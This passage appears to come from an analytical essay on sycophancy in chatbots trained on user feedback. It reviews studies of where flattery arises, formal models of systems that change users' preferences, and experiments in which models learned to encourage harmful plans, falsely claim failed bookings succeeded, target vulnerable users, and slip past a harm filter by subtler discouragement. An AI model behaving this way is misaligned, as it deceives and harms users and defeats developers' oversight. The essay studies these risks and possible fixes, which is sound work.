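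An October study, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that researchers have also been using one word for two behaviours. The study tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. It measured how far the model's preferred answer led a wrong one, and how much that lead shrank when the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". The answer changes only if the claim eliminates the lead.

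Base models already gave weight to such claims, and more weight to a professor's than to those of a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly preserved this ranking but multiplied the models' lead by two to twenty. A trained model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model without giving the user's claim any less weight.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, but every later version gave in more often than its base model, however sure it had been of its answer. Tülu 3 gave in most often after SFT and less often after the preference stage, while OLMo 2 gave in more often after each stage. If the user's reply named another answer, the trained models switched to it in 61–100% of cases.

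This helps explain why the base models did so badly in Yang and colleagues' test of correct answers. The rebuttals in that test named a wrong answer, and half of them came before the question, so the test combined both behaviours. Yao and colleagues found that the base model behind Tülu 3 switched its answer about half the time when a user's reply named an alternative.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a conflicting result in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They planted misleading hints in prompts, and four of five base models switched to the suggested answer less than 5% as often as their trained versions. They compared counts of switches, not rates, so part of the gap may arise because the base models answered fewer questions correctly to begin with. Their comparison also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those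 of the preference stage.

None of this refutes OpenAI's explanation. The studies are about where sycophancy first appears, whereas OpenAI was explaining why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the version before it. A new reward signal can worsen an existing tendency, whatever its origin. The studies also involve a different kind of preference data. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, developers used other language models to produce or choose the better answers, so these results provide little evidence about thumbs ratings from a model's own users.

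Human preferences may even have entered these models during SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT data was written by advanced chatbots that had already gone through preference training. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the April update with and without the thumbs signal. Its explanation is plausible, but it rests on the company's early judgement about several changes made at once.

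### Training on live conversations since April 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a more direct way to control sycophancy. In training GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on an offline test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. If OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and testing, some of that improvement may reflect the model learning what the scorer penalises.

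OpenAI had studied emotional reliance before the April update but had not included it in its release checks. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* later added tests for it.

GPT-5 also introduced a feedback loop through its router, which selects which of several models answers each message. OpenAI said that it trained the router continuously on signals such as users switching models and how often they preferred a response. The router's earlier choices could influence those signals. For example, someone who has had several poor answers from the fast model may start switching by habit, even when the router has selected the right model.

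Han and colleagues at Meta went further in using live feedback to train chat models. They trained a reward model to predict heart reactions from Meta AI's users, then tested the resulting chat models on the same service, with at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The researchers recommend using predicted hearts to decide which models to release, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

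*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, September 2025) proposed learning from what users write as well. It used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, users tried again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. One of the paper's two methods has the model rewrite its answer using the user's next message, then trains it to prefer the rewrite. The other ranks 64 possible answers with a reward model that is also given a summary of the user's past preferences.

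In 32.5% of comparisons with ChatGPT, an AI judge, asked to choose as the user would, preferred the original Llama model's answer. The share rose to 52.0% with rewriting and 51.3% with personal rewards. When poor examples were not discarded, the gain from rewriting shrank from 23.4 percentage points to 2.5, because real conversations include harmful feedback and requests that contradict earlier ones.

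These experiments used a fixed set of old conversations, so the model in training could not have influenced the people whose messages it learned from. The users' feedback was about ChatGPT's answers, which the model had not written, and Jin and colleagues even replaced those answers with Llama's.

They next recommend a live loop, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations, and they expect major gains from it. But each round of feedback would come from people who had already been talking to the previous version, which may have changed their judgement. A developer could check for this by keeping a hold-out group of users on a fixed older model.

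## Experiments in which a model or interface changes the person giving feedback

OpenAI's accounts of the April 2025 update leave open whether using ChatGPT had changed how people rated its answers. Researchers can test for such a change by controlling what people see before they rate an answer. Interpreting the results is easier with a definition of what it means for a system to change the person who judges it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a mathematical definition.

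### A taste that the system can change

The formal setup starts from the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step. In each step, the world is in state s, the agent takes action a, the world moves to state s′, and the agent receives a reward. The agent is trained to maximise its total reward, which is normally defined by a single, fixed reward function.

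Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, θ, for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, or anything else that affects how they evaluate events. The probability of moving to the next step is then

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so the agent's action can change the person as well as the world. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), which means that the same person may score the same event differently at different times.

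Suppose a chatbot answers a user twice, and its reward is the user's rating out of 10. At first, the user would rate a candid answer 6 and a flattering one 4. Receiving one flattering answer permanently changes these ratings to 3 for candid answers and 9 for flattering ones.

| First answer | Second answer | Ratings | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Candid | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| Candid | Flattering | 6 and 4 | 10 |
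| Flattering | Candid | 4 and 3 | 7 |
| Flattering | Flattering | 4 and 9 | 13 |

Changing the user's taste earns one point more than serving it. Over n answers, constant flattery earns 3n − 5 points more than constant candour, so the advantage grows the longer the person uses the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two possible tastes and a permanent change. If the changed person gives a higher average reward than the system could ever earn from the original person, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. In their example, showing a man called Bob a conspiracy theory loses 100 points the first time and earns 100 each time after that, because he has become a believer, so influencing him produces a net gain from the third step.

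In the chatbot example, the user originally prefers two candid answers to two flattering ones by 12 to 8, but after their taste changes, they prefer the flattering answers by 18 to 6. We can't decide from these numbers alone which taste should count. Most people would welcome a change with the same numbers if the chatbot had introduced the user to difficult music that they came to love.

### Eight definitions of alignment

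Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways a developer could decide in advance whose judgement counts, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Definition | Judgement that counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before they changed |
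| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | What the person would have thought without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their judgement, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves its development unchanged | Often allows the system to do almost nothing |
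| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to hold | Allows only what all of them prefer to inaction, which may be nothing |

The first two definitions favour flattery in the chatbot example. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF similar to the final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Judging by the user's initial taste would favour candour. But if the developer first measured that taste after months of flattery, the same definition would preserve the changed taste. Retraining the reward model periodically might not help, because the user would confirm the new preference.

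A myopic system, which maximises only its immediate reward, would also choose candour in this example because flattery loses two points on the first answer. But it will choose clickbait, which can earn an immediate click and reduce trust later. Shortening the period over which a system maximises reward therefore removes some incentives to influence people, but it also excludes the delayed harm of other kinds of influence from the system's calculation.

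These small, invented examples show that each definition can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the developer knows how every possible version of the person would judge each action. Real developers have to learn this from ratings, which makes their problem harder.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback would produce manipulation in practice. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and other language models played its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on those with the most positive and most negative feedback, then used the updated model for the next round. There were four kinds of conversation:

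- In the therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to give it, sometimes with practical advice.
- In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from making the trip.
- In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to do it.
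- In the political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's opinion, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one that was more than three times as large.

All the users in those runs gave feedback that rewarded harm, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations, so Williams and colleagues reran those conversations with a mixture of users. Background notes suggested that some users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still advising everyone else properly. The result did not depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

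A small calculation shows why the training could produce this pattern. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of good advice 20% of the time, while the other users approve of good advice 90% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time. A model that gives everyone good advice gets approval in 88.6% of conversations. If it gives harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable users, its approval rises to 90%. The gain is only 1.4 percentage points, but approval from the other users doesn't fall.

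Such narrowly targeted harm is hard to find. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data, even at 75% of the training examples, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. The safety data did improve the test scores, which could reassure a developer whose model was still harming people.

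### What filtering removed

Williams and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version they tried was consistently the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by commenting on the weather at their destination, and the filter was worse at detecting this.

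In the therapy and political conversations, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers and removed many of them. The model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. Filtering changes which answers the developer trains on, but the remaining ratings still come from users who reward harmful answers.

### Do simulated users support the claim?

The experiments provide different kinds of evidence about contaminated labels. In the therapy and political conversations, the users' tastes are fixed in advance and the model learns through training which answers they reward, which is an extreme case of biased ratings. In the booking conversations, a lie raises the rating because the user believes it.

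The advice conversations are the closest match to the problem in hospital records, because the chatbot's answer leads the user to act and the action changes later ratings. But Williams and colleagues built this effect into the simulation. A user who tried the harmful activity had a good experience and often rated the rest of the conversation more highly, a set-up the researchers call unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, so they can't show how months of use would affect someone's judgement.

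The researchers argue that their result matters if even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. Users may do so because they enjoy validation, overlook delayed harm or can't see what the chatbot did. This is a reasonable argument that targeting can happen, but it doesn't show how often it does. A language model playing a gullible user may also reward bad advice more consistently than a gullible person would, making the pattern easier to learn. Repeating the experiment with real people would repeatedly expose vulnerable users to harmful models.

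Observational data offer some support. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings.

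The share of rated conversations with this potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The models may have changed, different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more. Only an experiment that controls exposure could separate these explanations.

### Changing labels without changing values

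People's ratings can change without their values changing. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed how people turned the same values into labels, aiming to make the labels fit the assumptions of the algorithm that would learn from them.

Participants played a game in which they drove a vehicle around a grid. They lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. After learning the rules, they compared pairs of short paths and chose the one they preferred in each pair.

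Suppose a vehicle on path A makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a score of −1. On path B, it makes three moves toward the goal and collects nothing, for a score of −3. Someone who judges by points so far will prefer A, while someone who judges by the quality of the decisions will prefer B, because path A leaves the vehicle six moves farther from the goal than path B does. They disagree even though they value coins, moves and the goal in the same way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the first rule "partial return" and the second "regret".

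| Intervention | People with intervention / control | Effect toward points so far | Effect toward quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figure beside each path | 39 or 43 / 42 | Significant | Significant |
| Train people to use the rule | 10 / 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Train them in one game, collect labels in another | 10 / 10 | Significant | No meaningful difference |
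| Change the wording of the question | 9 / 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

In the first experiment, the researchers displayed the figures without telling people to use them. Training worked when people stayed in the same game, but only the simpler rule carried over to a new one. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game had tired participants.

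In the fourth experiment, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". They then retested the decision-making question in a version of the game where tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place. In the same version, they tested a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make people consider expected future points. Ten people answered each question, and neither question significantly shifted labels toward its intended rule. The new question instead shifted labels significantly toward the decision-quality rule.

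Most of these groups were very small. The statistical tests also seem to treat each labelled pair of paths as a separate observation, although one person supplied dozens of them, so the results may look more certain than they are. The first experiment, with about 40 people in each group, is the most convincing evidence that an interface can change labels.

In most cases, the new labels helped the algorithm learn a reward function that led to better play, although training people to count the points scored so far made learning worse. Influencing people can therefore make their labels more useful. The experiments concern paths in a game, but a chatbot's developer would have the same reason for caution if ratings changed after a redesign of the feedback button, because users might be answering a slightly different question even though they value the same things as before.

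### What flattery does to real people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how a chatbot's answers affect people's judgement. They first asked 11 leading models about 2,000 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every dispute, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

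They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One of these experiments also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether people were told it came from a person or an AI. In the third, people described a conflict from their own lives and exchanged eight rounds of messages with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model.

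The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Dilemma, varied tone (804 people) | Dilemma, varied source (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
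| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but the advice affected their judgement of the dispute just as much. A warm tone did not significantly change that judgement. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice.

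The quality ratings are evidence of bias, since the two groups rated different answers. The first two rows of the table show that the answers also changed how people saw their own behaviour. Someone who has become more certain of being right might well rate a critical answer lower next time. Cheng and colleagues did not test this. Doing so would have required both groups to rate the same later answer.

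The experiments had no group that received neutral replies, because the researchers found that people often took such replies as approval. Some of the differences between groups could therefore come from critical answers making people doubt themselves and dislike the chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer experiment that did include a neutral chatbot. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI to talk to. People are usually more inclined to ask close friends and family for advice than an AI. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The effect was small (0.19 standard deviations), but it appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It seemed to depend more on people feeling understood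 than on their becoming more certain. This is better evidence that exposure changes what people want from an adviser, though the experiment still didn't measure whether they would rate the same answer differently.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the AI was measurably sycophantic. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, but the information in its advice usually had more influence than its sycophancy. Participants did not prefer greater sycophancy.

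The two results may differ because Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval in disputes where people had something to feel guilty about, while Schwardmann studied a much wider range of decisions, using advice that contained useful arguments as well as flattery. So we can't assume that ratings of a tax answer will change in the same way as ratings of advice about a quarrel.

Reactions also vary from person to person. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions among ChatGPT users from the second half of 2025. Some users found the constant praise irritating and trusted the chatbot less once they noticed it. Others, who were coping with trauma or isolation, deliberately sought affirmation. People who post about the subject are not typical users, but their accounts suggest that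 long exposure could lead some people to rate flattery lower and others to rate it higher.

### When the label is an opinion

In a hospital, a contaminated label still records an event. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the patient in the sepsis example without the alert, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Similarly, the experts who reviewed coma cases were all estimating whether the patient would have woken, even though they often disagreed.

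A rating has no separate event of this kind behind it. A user might have rated a flattering answer 4 before using a chatbot for a year, and now rate it 9. Both ratings would be sincere. The 9 is causally contaminated, because it would have been different without the chatbot. That makes it the wrong label for estimating what people would think if they had never used the chatbot, but it doesn't make it a worse judgement of the answer. A student may resent a tutor who won't just give them solutions, and appreciate the same tutor after learning to solve problems alone.

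Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including being asked about them. They cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. If they are right, removing the chatbot produces a judgement formed under other influences, such as friends, advertising and the wording of the question, rather than revealing a preference that already existed.

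The difference between medicine and chatbots is one of degree. A developer can check whether a chatbot booked a flight without asking the user. In hospitals, transfer to intensive care depends partly on a doctor's judgement, even when the records treat it as an outcome. Labels are hardest to check when they record whether advice was kind, wise or enjoyable, because there is often nothing except people's judgement to check them against.

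### Raters who have not used the model

The closest counterpart to a hold-out set is a group of raters who have not used the current model, such as users the developer has kept on an older one. Their ratings could show how far the chatbot has influenced other people's ratings, and could also serve as training labels. None of the experiments above had such a group rate the same answers as exposed users. If several weeks of exposure changed ratings by 0.19 standard deviations, the size of the change in advice-seeking in the three-week experiment, a study would need about 440 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, according to a standard sample-size formula.

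Unexposed raters can still be biased. Suppose 55% of them prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, compared with 70% of the chatbot's regular users. Using only the unexposed raters' ratings removes the 15 points that came from using the chatbot, but the reward model still scores flattering answers higher. This is a realistic concern because Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic answers after a single reply.

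Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of hired raters. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't learn to treat gullible raters differently, and training can exploit only weaknesses that annotators tend to share. The readers' votes that Cheng and colleagues used also came from outsiders, and they revealed a problem that would not have shown up in the participants' own ratings. But outsiders may not know what a distressed user needs, and the votes reflect the norms of one online community.

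It is also hard to find people whom chatbots have not influenced. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Assigning people to an older model removes the influence of the latest version, but not whatever influence earlier versions had.

Carroll and colleagues formally define influence as a departure from the way a person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing, which they call its natural evolution. Researchers can estimate this natural evolution from a group that was not exposed to the system. Training on that group's ratings is a separate decision, and it gives up any improvement in judgement that the system might have brought about.

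### Ratings given after the consequences

A developer could also wait to collect ratings until people know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which a language model simulates the consequences before anyone gives a rating. Its main example is a shopping assistant that can see the features of three products when the customer can't.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three available models has it. If the assistant claims that one does, the customer buys it and leaves happy. An honest assistant makes no sale and may get a lower rating. Once the television arrives and the customer learns that it isn't 8K, the dishonest assistant should get the lower rating.

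Liang and colleagues measured true utility as 0 if the simulated customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1. When they trained Llama-2-7b on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. When the customer saw the outcome before rating, satisfaction and true utility both rose, and true utility became positive. They found similar patterns for restaurant recommendations and advice about courses.

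The method works because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant claimed. An exaggerated description can change what the customer expects, but not the television's resolution. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant's answer can't influence them, so training does not reward attempts to do so.

The training experiments used language models to simulate both the customers and the world. Liang and colleagues also tested the assistant trained with hindsight on real participants, and it improved both objective results and satisfaction. This is the best evidence for any of these repairs, but it applies to purchases and similar choices whose results a customer can check against a stated requirement.

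Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings from real chatbot users. Users generally gave high ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement, but ratings were lower where users had acted on the advice and expressed regret. These were different conversations, so the comparison doesn't show that the same people changed their minds. It also can't detect harm to people who never regret what they did.

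Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a user, Alice, asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does, and she ends up content with an unhealthy diet. A rating collected later would still be high, because the assistant has changed the standard by which she judges the result.

Waiting also shows the results of only one course of action. Suppose a chatbot tells someone they were right in a quarrel, so they don't apologise and the friendship ends. They may conclude that the friend was unreasonable and the advice was good. Nobody sees what would have happened if they had apologised, just as nobody sees whether a coma patient would have recovered if doctors had not withdrawn life support.

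A trial could estimate this for a group of people, though not for each friendship. Researchers could randomly give some users candid advice and others affirming advice, then ask months later whether they were still in touch with the other person. The outcome would then be an event, as in a hospital, instead of a rating. Someone would still have to decide whether staying in touch was the better outcome, since some friendships may have been worth ending.
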